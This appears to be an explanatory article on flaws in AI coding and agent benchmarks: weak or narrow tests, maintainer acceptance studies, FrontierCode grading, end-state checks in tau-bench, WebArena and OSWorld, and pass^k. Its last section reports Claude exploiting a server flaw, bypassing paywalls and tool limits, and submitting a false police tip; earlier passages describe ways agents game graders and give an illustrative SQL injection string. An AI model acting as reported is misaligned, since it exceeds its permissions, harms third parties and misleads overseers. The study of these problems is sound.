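Before OpenAI's audit, other researchers had found incorrect patches that passed the tests. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, noticed that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed. They ran each project's full test suite on the passing patches from three systems, and 7.8% failed.

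Some wrong patches pass even the full set of tests. SymPy lets a user create a point on a plane from two coordinates, and it is supposed to reject imaginary numbers. One issue reports that it also rejects ordinary numbers when automatic evaluation is off. The original fix corrects the check for imaginary numbers. A system called CodeStory instead skipped the check whenever automatic evaluation was off, so SymPy then accepted imaginary numbers as well as ordinary ones.

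Wang and colleagues had a language model write tests on which the two patches would behave differently, and found such a test for 29.6% of the passing patches. An issue often leaves room for more than one behavior, so a difference isn't necessarily a fault. They examined 77 of these patches by hand and judged 28.6% to be definitely wrong. They estimate that faulty patches raised the three systems' scores by about six points.

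*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests in SWE-bench Verified through a form of mutation testing. A language model wrote plausible but wrong versions of each original fix, and whenever one passed, the model wrote a new test to catch it. The new tests rejected 2,184 (19.8%) of the 11,041 previously passing patches from the 30 best systems on the public ranking. The top system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it to fifth place.

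Stronger tests can also be too narrow. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 tasks required details of the original fix, and they had to correct those tests by hand. Without those 53 tasks, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. One issue is a request for Django to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which can hold only text. The original fix converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches don't, so they crash if someone has entered the password as a number. Django's maintainers would presumably want to avoid that crash, but Yu and colleagues don't mention numeric passwords in their summary of the issue, so the new test could count as wide. Most of the errors were less debatable. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had faulty logic and 35 handled the main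 case but missed others, while only seven had a mismatch of data types, as in the password example.

### SWE-Bench Pro

When OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, it recommended *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) instead. This benchmark contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects. Anyone can download 731 of them. Scale AI, the company behind the benchmark, keeps another 858 secret so that it can check later whether developers have tuned their systems to the public ones. The last 276 come from code that Scale AI bought from startups.

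Deng and colleagues tried to prevent the problems of the earlier benchmarks. They took the public tasks from projects with copyleft licences to reduce contamination. These licences require anyone who distributes a modified version of the code to release it under the same terms, which gives AI companies a legal reason not to train on it. They added a list of requirements to each task to prevent wide tests. To prevent narrow ones, they gave the names of any functions that the tests call, which would have solved the problem with get_annotation. The tasks are also larger, and the original fixes average 107 lines across four files.

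OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 41.8% of the public tasks and 15.7% of the tasks from startups. Contamination could explain part of the gap, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with.

According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Deng and colleagues list 43.6% for the best model they tested, so the size of the rise depends on the starting point. In July 2026 OpenAI audited these tasks too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 tasks based on the instructions, the tests and the models' attempts. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. In a separate review, five software engineers examined each flagged task.

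Agents found 200 broken tasks (27.4%) in their review, and engineers found 249 (34.1%) in theirs. OpenAI concluded that about 30% of the benchmark is broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter hadn't flagged, so there may be more broken tasks.

The audit again found narrow tests, and prompts that left out something the tests required. It also found misleading prompts, which point a system towards the wrong behavior, and tests with low coverage, which accept incomplete work. The agents and engineers disagreed most about low coverage, which the engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks and the agents in 4.1%.

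### How a score can exceed the share of sound tasks

If about 30% of the tasks are broken, the best system, which scored 80.3%, must have passed some of the broken ones. Its score corresponds to 587 tasks, but by the agents' count only 531 are not known to be broken, so it must have passed at least 56 broken tasks. By the engineers' count, it must have passed at least 105.

Systems can still pass some broken tasks. Low-coverage tests make a task easier because a partial solution is enough. A system can also meet a hidden requirement by following the conventions in the surrounding code or by remembering the original fix. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) points out that when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it mentioned evidence of memorisation in a note on the model's SWE-Bench Pro score. Some systems have also copied the fix from the project's stored history,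 which a later section covers.

A score above 70% is therefore possible without cheating. But a system that has memorized many old fixes could outscore one that has memorized none and solves more of the sound tasks. Suppose 70% of the tasks are sound. If the first system solves 75% of the sound tasks and passes 90% of the broken ones, it scores 79.5%. If the second solves 85% of the sound tasks and passes 30% of the broken ones, it scores 68.5%.

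### Datacurve's audit

In May 2026, two months before OpenAI's second audit, a startup called Datacurve published its own check of SWE-Bench Pro. VentureBeat, a technology news site, reports that Datacurve picked 30 tasks at random and ran ten model configurations on each of them three times, for 900 attempts in total. A language model then judged whether each patch solved the problem. Datacurve found that the benchmark's tests accepted wrong patches 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time.

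These figures must be shares of all the attempts, meaning that the tests accepted a wrong patch in 8.5% of attempts and rejected a correct one in 24%. Together they make 32.5%, which matches Datacurve's finding that the tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of all attempts. If the figures were instead the error rates *a* and *b* from the first section, which are measured separately for wrong and correct patches, the overall rate would lie between 8.5% and 24%.

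The actual error rates are higher. If the tests passed half of all attempts, 41.5% of attempts would be correct and pass, 8.5% would be wrong but pass, and 24% would be correct but fail. In total, 65.5% would be correct. The tests would therefore reject 37% of the correct patches (24/65.5) and accept 25% of the wrong ones (8.5/34.5). At those rates, a true difference of ten points between two systems would appear as a difference of less than four points in their pass rates.

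Datacurve had a commercial reason to find fault with SWE-Bench Pro, because it was launching a rival benchmark, DeepSWE. It used the same method on DeepSWE and found that the tests wrongly accepted 0.3% of attempts and wrongly rejected 1.1%. The judge was a language model, which makes mistakes, and with only 30 tasks, a few bad ones can change the result considerably. But Datacurve published its data and the records of the attempts, and OpenAI later found serious faults in a similar share of SWE-Bench Pro's tasks. Datacurve counted attempts and OpenAI counted tasks, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they make it unlikely that Datacurve invented the problem.

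The models' scores are further apart on DeepSWE than on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.5 scored highest on DeepSWE, at 70%, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored zero, down from 39% on SWE-Bench Pro. The wider spread may come from larger tasks rather than better tests. DeepSWE's reference solutions add an average of 668 lines of code, compared with 120 for SWE-Bench Pro, and a small model may be unable to do tasks of that size.

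### Proposed remedies

One remedy is to write new tasks instead of taking them from a project's history. Epoch AI describes DeepSWE as 113 original tasks whose solutions the benchmark's developers never submitted to the projects concerned. Each task has handwritten tests that check what the program does, regardless of how it is written. Creating tasks this way takes much more work than collecting pull requests and allows new mistakes. *Auditing DeepSWE* (2026) points out that if a reference solution fails its own tests, at least one of the two must be wrong. A benchmark's developers can easily check for this by running every reference solution before release. The audit also found no earlier version of one task's solution in the project's code, pull requests or issues, which fits Datacurve's claim of originality but covers only one of the 113 tasks.

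Private code also reduces contamination. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) presents tasks, such as correcting bills or calculating taxes, from code that the company licensed from other businesses. The best system, Fable 5.1 with Claude Code, both from Anthropic, solved 38.8%. There are only ten tasks, though, and outsiders can't inspect the code for faults.

Snorkel AI's *Senior SWE-Bench* proposes having an AI agent read each submitted patch and write tests to suit it, following instructions from experts. In the Pylint task, such an agent could find the name the system gave its function and test that function. The instructions to the system can then be short, like a message from a colleague, because they don't have to list every name that the tests use. But the agent may write an easier test for one patch than for another, so evaluators would need to measure its errors, as they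 do for an AI judge.

Ganhotra wants benchmark developers to disclose more about their existing tests, and sums up the proposal as "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under the proposal, anyone who publishes a score should also publish how people reviewed the tasks, which tasks they removed, any unstated requirements in the tests, and how they checked for contamination. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher should also report a separate score for those tasks.

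OpenAI's two audits don't meet this standard, because the company published its findings without saying which tasks it considers flawed. If it released the labels for SWE-Bench Pro, anyone could recalculate a system's score on the roughly 500 tasks that the reviewers didn't find broken. Ganhotra would apply the same rule to companies' internal benchmarks. For example, when OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it reported a score of 73.1% on the benchmark Expert-SWE (Internal) but didn't describe the tasks or explain how it had checked them.

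## Code that passes the tests and code that maintainers accept

Even if a project's tests accepted every patch that solved the issue and no others, a maintainer could have good reasons to reject a patch that passed. The programmer might have pasted the same 30 lines into four files, so that anyone who later changes one copy has to remember the other three. Or the new code might work for ordinary users but let an attacker read their data.

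The first patch has poor maintainability, meaning the code will be hard to change later. The second has poor security. ISO/IEC 25010, the software-quality standard from the first section, lists both properties separately from functional suitability. Tests reveal little about either property because they run the code as it is today, mostly on inputs that ordinary users would enter.

### METR's study of maintainers

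In March 2026 METR, the nonprofit that also tested GPU kernels, published a study of whether maintainers would accept patches that pass the tests in SWE-bench Verified. METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx (a documentation generator) and one of pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches that GPT-5 and four Claude models wrote for 95 issues. METR didn't tell them where any patch came from, and asked them to review each one as they would any other pull request, but to ignore missing tests.

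The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. Reviewers differ in taste, and the maintainers rated the average human patch as about 90% of the way to acceptable, so most of the human patches they rejected were probably close.

METR therefore reported acceptance relative to this human baseline. If the maintainers would accept a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, METR divides that by the baseline of 68% and gets 50%. The test score needs no adjustment because every human patch passes the tests. Acceptance averaged 24.2 percentage points below the test score after the adjustment, compared with 34.9 points before it. These gaps imply that the average model passed the tests on about 58% of the tasks and wrote an acceptable patch for about 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

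The adjustment assumes that maintainers are as likely to reject a good AI patch as a good human one. It also relies on only 47 patches, so the 68% has a margin of error of about 13 points either way, and METR's error estimates leave out this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points if the true figure were 55%, and about 30 points if it were 81%. METR also tried a more forgiving measure, which counted a patch as a success if the maintainer considered it more than 80% of the way to acceptable. The adjusted gap was about the same, so minor complaints don't explain the gap.

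### Why the maintainers rejected patches

METR recorded the main reason for each rejection:

- Core functionality: the patch doesn't resolve the issue, or it has bugs.
- Breaks other code: the patch damages something else in the project.
- Code quality: the code is long-winded, for example, or ignores the project's conventions.
- Other: the maintainer gave no reason that fits the categories above.

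Patches that pass the tests but have functional bugs or break other code are false acceptances, like the wrong SymPy patch in the previous section. Better tests could catch them. Even a sound test suite would not cover the quality problems that maintainers complain about, but those explain only part of the 24-point gap.

The mix of reasons for rejection differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had functional faults. Claude Opus 4 had barely more patches accepted than 3.7 Sonnet, but many of its failures were now due to code quality alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly on code quality, and GPT-5 was substantially weaker than the Anthropic models in that area.

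METR doesn't conclude that the models couldn't write acceptable code. A human contributor usually gets comments and revises the patch, whereas each model had one attempt, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The issues were also old, so the maintainers couldn't run their projects' usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human patches. The newest model tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from late 2025, and later models may do better.

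The study covers small fixes, for which the human patches changed about 17 lines on average. In a smaller study in 2025, METR compared one model's test results with METR's own review of the code on 18 tasks. The human versions of those changes averaged more than 500 lines, so METR doesn't treat the two studies' results as strictly comparable.

The evidence that the gap is growing is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. When METR included only models that led the field at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1, and on scikit-learn it reversed.

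### One wrongly rejected issue in 27

METR assumed that maintainers would reject any patch that failed the tests. It checked this by having them review 31 failing patches for 27 issues. They would have accepted a failing patch for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%). Yet OpenAI's audit of the same benchmark found narrow or wide tests, which can reject correct patches, in 54% of the tasks it examined.

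Most of the difference arises because OpenAI chose tasks that its o3 model often failed. The 75 tasks with narrow or wide tests make up 15% of the full benchmark. METR's result comes from only 27 issues, so it is compatible with a true rate as high as 19%.

METR and OpenAI also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task if its tests could reject some correct patch. METR counted an issue only if a patch failed the tests and a maintainer would have merged it anyway. If a patch solved the issue with clumsy code but failed an overly narrow test, the maintainer would probably have rejected it too, and METR would not have counted it. The figure therefore supports METR's assumption about failing patches, but it isn't good evidence that the tests are sound.

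### How FrontierCode grades a patch

METR's method requires a maintainer to read every patch. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark for which maintainers instead write down in advance what they would accept. More than 20 maintainers built 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, spending over 40 hours on each task. Cognition, which sells a coding agent called Devin, developed the benchmark.

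Each task has two kinds of criteria. Blockers are requirements a patch must meet before a maintainer would merge it, such as producing the right result and leaving unrelated files unchanged. Non-blockers cover qualities such as readability, where a maintainer might accept a weakness. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero, and any other patch gets the weighted share of the criteria it meets. For example, if a task has three blockers and two non-blockers, all weighted equally, a patch that meets every blocker and one non-blocker scores 80%, while a patch that meets both non-blockers but only two blockers scores zero.

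Ordinary tests check the patch's behavior, and the project's own commands check that it builds and follows the formatting rules. A language model grades code quality against written instructions, which introduces the biases of AI judges. Lu and colleagues add three less common checks.

An evaluator can check the tests that an agent writes by running them on the original code, where they must fail. If a test for a bug passes while the bug is still there, it can't detect the bug. This check is easy to satisfy when the task is to add a function, though. Any test that calls the new function will fail on the old code because the function doesn't exist there, even if the test never checks the result.

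Another check limits the scope of the patch. It can restrict which files the agent may change and how many lines it may add, and a language model can judge whether an edit stays within a particular function. This discourages an agent from rewriting a whole file to fix one line. But the maintainer has to guess how much a good solution needs to change, and a limit that is too tight will reject good patches.

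The last one deals with narrow tests through a tool called mutagent, which uses a language model to adapt the tests to the patch. In the Pylint task from the previous section, it could replace the name get_annotation with the name the agent chose. The model could also adapt a test so far that a wrong patch passes, which is the same risk as with Snorkel AI's proposal to write new tests for each patch.

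Before Cognition accepts a task, the task's author tries to pass it with a deliberately wrong solution, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference to see whether the criteria reject it. The author also writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100%. Lu and colleagues describe the result in two different ways, as an 81% lower rate of false acceptances than SWE-Bench Pro and as 81% fewer errors of both kinds than other leading benchmarks. Cognition keeps the tasks private to avoid contamination, so outsiders can't easily check either claim.

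### The LOG_WARNING task

One FrontierCode task comes from a command-line tool, written in C++, that prints warnings in many places. The agent has to write a function, LOG_WARNING, that adds the prefix "warning:" to a message and sends it to standard error, the channel programs use for error messages. The agent must then use this function for every warning in the code.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wants the whole message to go through the new function, roughly like this:

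`LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes names.\n" << "Use it with care.\n";`

Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line only and sent the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

`LOG_WARNING() << "This option removes names.\n";`
`std::cerr << "Use it with care.\n";`

Both versions print the same text, so a test that reads the output can't distinguish them. But if the maintainer later changes LOG_WARNING to write to a log file, the first version will send the whole message to the file, while the second will send only the first line and still print the rest on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

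A maintainer could reasonably ask for this change, and the task calls for the new function in every warning. But a score of zero is harsh, because a patch that doesn't compile would get the same score. In an ordinary review, the maintainer would leave a comment and the contributor would fix the problem in a few minutes.

An evaluator could also test for this fault by making LOG_WARNING write to a file, running the tool, and checking that nothing from the warning reaches the screen. Such a test checks maintainability by making a likely future change, but somebody has to think of the change first. No test of this kind would detect a confusing variable name.

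### FrontierCode scores

At the launch in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest: 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. GPT-5.5 came second on the hardest 50 with 6.3%. Because an acceptable patch can earn less than full marks, the models met all the blockers at least as often as these scores indicate.

Scores from different versions of the benchmark aren't comparable. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026), an announcement of one of Cognition's own models, reports that Opus 4.8 scored 46.5% on the hardest 100 tasks in version 1.1, 12 points more than the same model had scored a month earlier. In version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, agents may use the internet, but a run scores zero if the agent consults a source that contains the solution.

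Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published in October, introduced larger tasks from more projects, with 43% more blockers. It compares eight models on both versions:

| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 (Cognition) | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
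| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

The scores span 11 points on version 1.1 and 28 points on version 2.0. Style is only part of what separates the models. Version 2.0 places more weight on thoroughness, which means meeting requirements that the agent could have worked out for itself. If a user reports a bug in one part of the code and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Whether it does is a question of functional correctness that an ordinary test could check.

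OpenAI's auditors counted wide tests as faults, whereas Cognition includes some unstated requirements on purpose. Whether an unstated requirement is fair depends on what a competent contributor would infer from the request and the code. Nobody could have guessed from the SymPy issue about zero that the tests also covered two other issues. By contrast, it is fair to expect a contributor to look for a second copy of a reported bug, because that is a normal part of fixing it. Maintainers themselves will disagree about some cases in between, as METR's 68% suggests.

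Cognition has a commercial interest in these results. It used version 1.1 to promote its own model in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026), which puts the model within a point of Anthropic's Fable 5.1 at 64% less cost. On version 2.0, SWE-2 fell from third place to sixth among the eight models in the table, so Cognition doesn't seem to have designed the new version to favor its own model. Artificial Analysis, an outside tester, now runs its own implementation of version 2.0 for its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*, with 132 tasks and three attempts at each. Its results can be used to check the scores Cognition publishes, but the benchmark still reflects Cognition's view of what makes a patch acceptable.

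### Code that works but is insecure

A program can do everything its user asked for and still be unsafe to run. Suppose an online shop lets customers search their past orders, and the program pastes whatever the customer types into a database query. When customer 7 searches for a lamp, the query is:

`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 7 AND item = 'lamp'`

Tests that search for lamps and chairs will pass. But if the customer types `lamp' OR 'a' = 'a`, the query becomes:

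`SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = 7 AND item = 'lamp' OR 'a' = 'a'`

Like Python, SQL groups "and" before "or", and 'a' always equals 'a', so the query returns every customer's orders. This attack is called SQL injection.

A tester who knows about SQL injection can test an input that might reveal another customer's orders. But no input should reveal them, and an attacker will look for one that the tester missed. Other security faults don't affect the program's output. If a website stores passwords as plain text, users can still log in normally. The fault matters only when somebody steals the database, so an evaluator has to inspect how the program stores passwords.

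Maintainers miss such faults too. While Cognition was preparing FrontierCode 2.0, one of its auditing agents found a security vulnerability in a project's own implementation of a task, which people at Cognition reviewed and reported to the maintainers. One case can't show how common this is, but the audits often found subtler problems in the projects' solutions. In 80% of the tasks, Cognition's final reference solution differs from the project's original pull request. A maintainer's approval is therefore an imperfect standard for both security and correctness.

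### Failing code that programmers still find useful

Tests can also undervalue code. In a 2023 Microsoft study, *Aligning Offline Metrics and Human Judgments of Value for Code Generation Models*, Dibia, Fourney and colleagues asked 49 professional programmers to rate code that five models had written for HumanEval problems. The programmers saw each model's code beside the reference solution and judged whether the two did the same thing, how useful the model's code would be as a starting point, and how much effort it would take to correct.

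The programmers rated 75 of the 77 pieces of code that passed the tests as at least somewhat useful. They gave the same rating to 90 of the 213 that failed, or 42%. For example, the model's code for counting the even and odd digits of a number failed the tests, but it needed only a short addition to take the number's absolute value.

The programmers' ratings of how useful the code was correlated more strongly with their ratings of how easy it was to correct (0.94) than with their ratings of its accuracy (0.87). Some of the 0.94 correlation may come from the format, since the same person answered both questions about the same code one after the other.

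Dibia and colleagues then looked for an automatic score that would match the usefulness ratings. They used edit similarity, which counts the single-character changes needed to turn the model's code into the reference solution, divides by the length of the longer text, and subtracts the result from 1. If the longer text has 200 characters and 14 changes are needed, the similarity is 1 − 14/200 = 0.93. They combined this measure with the tests by giving code that passes a score of 1 and code that fails its edit similarity. The combined score had a correlation of 0.70 with usefulness, compared with about 0.61 for the tests alone and 0.48 for edit similarity alone.

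Similarity to the reference gives only a rough estimate of how much work remains. The backwards sorting program from the first section needs one edit, but a programmer may spend an hour finding it. Edit similarity predicted the programmers' effort ratings less well than the test result did.

The 42% is probably higher than it would be in everyday use. Dibia and colleagues chose many problems on which the tests and edit similarity disagreed, including code that failed but closely resembled the reference. The programmers also had a correct solution in front of them, which makes a fault much easier to spot. The problems were short exercises, and finding the one wrong line in a patch that spans several files takes longer, particularly for someone who didn't write the patch.

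The programmers also estimated the effort of correcting the code without actually correcting it, and such estimates can be far off. In early 2025, METR timed open-source developers on their tasks and found that AI tools slowed them down, when the best models could resolve 40–52% of the issues in SWE-bench Verified.

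## Bookings, web tasks and computer use, checked by the end state

AI agents, which take a series of actions with tools such as a web browser, also do many tasks that involve no programming. Suppose you ask an agent to book a table for four at seven on Friday. An evaluator can check the end state, here the contents of the restaurant's database after the agent has finished. The agent passes if the database contains a reservation in your name for the right time and number of people, regardless of which buttons it clicked or in what order.

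The agent passes if the Friday reservation exists, even if it also booked a table for Saturday and the restaurant will charge you when you don't turn up. It also passes if it sent your card number to the wrong website, or told you that you can cancel for free when you can't.

### How three benchmarks decide success

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on customer service for an online shop and an airline. The agent gets a policy document and tools that read and change the company's database, and a language model plays the customer. When the conversation ends, the evaluator compares the whole database with the expected final state. For some tasks, it also searches the agent's messages for information the customer needed.

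In one task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop allows only one return or exchange per order. Davis wants whichever saves her more money and wants to know both amounts. Returning the bottle saves $54.04 and the exchange saves $41.64. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, refund the right card, make no other change to the database, and mention both 54.04 and 41.64.

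This check would catch an error like the extra Saturday booking, because any additional change makes the database differ from the expected one. It would miss an agent that returned the bottle but swapped the two amounts when telling Davis, because the evaluator only searches for the numbers. Yao and colleagues point out that an agent would also pass if it made the return without asking Davis to confirm, which breaks the shop's policy.

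Comparing whole databases works only if a task has only one right outcome. If a task doesn't specify how the customer prefers to pay, the simulated customer may answer differently between conversations, and an agent that follows the answer could fail. To find such gaps, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and examined the tasks it rarely or never passed. The benchmark's successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can also change things, as in a technical support call, according to *MUA-RL* (2025).

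*WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on websites that the evaluator hosts. It checks the result of the agent's actions, whereas earlier benchmarks compared the actions with a reference sequence and so rejected agents that reached the same result by a different route. *WebChoreArena* (2025), an extension with more tedious tasks, lists the methods of checking. If the task is a question, the evaluator may require an exact match with the reference answer, look for the reference anywhere in the agent's answer, or use a language model to judge whether the two mean the same. If the task is to change something, a program reads the relevant parts of the page afterwards. Some tasks also check which web address the agent ended on.

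For a restaurant booking, such a program could open the page that lists your reservations and read the date and time of the one on Friday. It would miss an extra reservation on Saturday unless the evaluator had also written a check for extras.

OSWorld tests agents on whole computers. Its 369 tasks involve websites, desktop programs and files (*Design Space for Scaling Continuous Memory in Multimodal Computer-Use Agents*, 2025). Each task has its own starting state and script for checking the result (*OSWorld*, 2024). If the task were to save a spreadsheet as a PDF in a certain folder, the script could open the file and compare its contents with the expected ones.

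Scores on OSWorld are now high. An agent from a company in Zhejiang led the ranking with 90.2%, according to a Chinese news report from August 2026 (赵, *中国智能体登顶OSWorld 90.2%成功率拿下双项冠军*). Scores are lower on OSWorld 2.0, a newer version. Cross (2026), in *AI Agents Reach 73% on OSWorld 2.0 Benchmark*, reports that Simular's agent Sai scored 73% on it that month, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol with about 63%.

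### Tasks that are impossible by design

Some τ-bench tasks are deliberately impossible. For example, a customer asks to cancel a non-refundable ticket and get the money back. The agent should look up the ticket and refuse. Without such tasks, an agent that granted every request would look better than it is. The correct end state for these tasks is an unchanged database, so an agent passes if it changes nothing.

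Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, tested an agent that does nothing. It passed 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o had scored about 35% on the airline tasks. That score is hard to interpret because 19 of the 50 airline tasks required no change, so in principle all of GPT-4o's successes could have come from those. The lower score doesn't mean GPT-4o was less useful than an agent that does nothing.

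To distinguish a proper refusal from inaction, the evaluator needs a second condition, such as requiring the agent to tell the customer that the ticket is non-refundable. If the restaurant is full on Friday, an agent that makes no booking also has to tell you, or you may turn up expecting a table. τ-bench can search the agent's messages for required text, but the tasks that the do-nothing agent passed didn't require any. Similarly, WebArena's language-model judge accepted an empty reply for tasks with the reference answer "N/A".

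An agent that refuses every request would pass the impossible tasks even with the second condition. An evaluator could pair each impossible task with a possible one, such as the same request for a refundable ticket, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly. That agent would then score zero.

### Flaws in the checks

Zhu and colleagues assessed ten widely used agent benchmarks against a checklist. In seven of them, the check could be wrong about whether the agent had done the task. Seven of the ten had faults in the tasks, such as shortcuts that let an agent pass without the ability the task was meant to measure.

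An agent can take one such shortcut when the checker looks for the reference answer anywhere in its reply. Asked which evening a restaurant has a free table, it can list all seven days and be sure to include the right one. Zhu and colleagues tested an agent that prints the entire τ-bench database. It passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks, slightly more than the agent that does nothing.

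A language-model judge can avoid that problem but makes its own mistakes. One WebArena question asks how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes. The judge accepted an agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, which add up to 53. Zhu and colleagues estimate that WebArena's faults raise scores by 1.4 to 5.2%.

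The errors were much larger in CVE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents attack websites with known security faults. In one attack, the agent sends the database a command to pause if a guess is correct, then uses the delay to tell whether it was. The check looked for the pause command, SLEEP, in the database's log, so an agent could pass by putting SLEEP anywhere in a query, even if the database never ran it. This flaw raised success rates by 32.5 points. Another attack requires making the website contact a forbidden server, but agents could contact the server themselves for the same credit. Success rates fell by 10% after Zhu and colleagues blocked this route. Overall, their corrections reduced the overestimate by 33 points.

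On OSWorld, by contrast, the errors lowered scores. Some of its tasks use live websites, and the checking scripts look for particular elements on the page. When the sites changed their layout, addresses or features, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks broke. Zhu and colleagues say this lowered the Chrome score of UI-TARS, then the best open-source agent, by 28 points. The 13 tasks are 28% of the 46, so the score could fall that far only if UI-TARS would otherwise have passed all 13. The 28-point figure is therefore probably close to an upper limit.

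A more recent audit suggests that wrongful failures are still common. Qian (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, examined 150 attempts that five web, office and desktop benchmarks had marked as failures, and found that 15.3% of these verdicts were wrong. The evaluator had rejected a valid result in 10.7% of the attempts, and the task itself was broken in 4.7%. If a benchmark marks 40% of an agent's attempts as failures and 10.7% of those were valid, the wrongful rejections alone lower the agent's score by about four points. The audit covered only failures, so it can't show how many passes were undeserved.

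Benchmark developers can repair many of these faults. *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026) uses WebArena-Verified, a revised release with audited tasks and reference answers. Its evaluators are deterministic, so they always give the same verdict on the same result.

### Succeeding every time

Pass@k suits a programmer who can test several versions of a function and keep one that works. An agent making a booking for a customer usually gets one attempt, and a failed attempt may leave a wrong reservation behind. A company with thousands of customers also needs the agent to handle the same request correctly every time.

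Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and the attempts are independent, pass^4 is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Pass@4, the chance that at least one of the four attempts succeeds, is 1 − 0.2⁴, or about 99.8%.

| Number of attempts (k) | pass^k: all succeed | pass@k: at least one succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
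| 2 | 64% | 96% |
| 4 | 41% | 99.8% |
| 8 | 17% | over 99.99% |

To estimate pass^k from *n* attempts with *c* successes, Yao and colleagues use a formula like the one for pass@k:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k).

This is the share of all possible sets of *k* attempts that contain only successes. If 8 of 10 attempts succeed, 70 of the 210 possible sets of four contain no failures, so the estimate is 33%. Raising the observed rate of 0.8 to the fourth power gives 41%, but that method gives estimates that are too high on average when the true rate is unknown.

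The benchmark score is the average over all tasks, so it also depends on how the failures are spread across them. An agent that always succeeds on 80% of the tasks and always fails on the rest has a pass^k of 80% for every *k*. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of the shop tasks in one attempt, and its pass^8 was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard for it, its pass^8 would have been about 2% (0.61⁸). GPT-4o must therefore have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

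However, repeated attempts can show reliability only if the check on each attempt is sound. The agent that does nothing has a pass^k of 38% on the airline tasks for every *k*, so its lead over GPT-4o can only grow as *k* increases.

### Claude's actions on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described cases in which Claude had done things it shouldn't have on real websites and servers. The company sorts them into four groups:

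- Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact and doesn't name the organisations, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

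Suppose the task is to find a figure that a website provides only to paying customers. A check that compares the answer with the reference will pass Claude if it gets around the paywall and reports the right figure, but fail an agent that stops and explains that the figure costs money. A check that looks only at the end state can therefore reward what Anthropic calls "persistence", which means working around a restriction instead of stopping when Claude can't complete the task as given. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) quotes Anthropic using this term for most of the behaviours the article describes.

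In one case, the end state was harmful. Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks for randomly selected web pages. On 18 July it came to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders and submitted a tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), Claude wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description in the area", although the website gave no description of the killer. Its instructions ruled out logging in, entering personal data, making purchases and submitting anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms.

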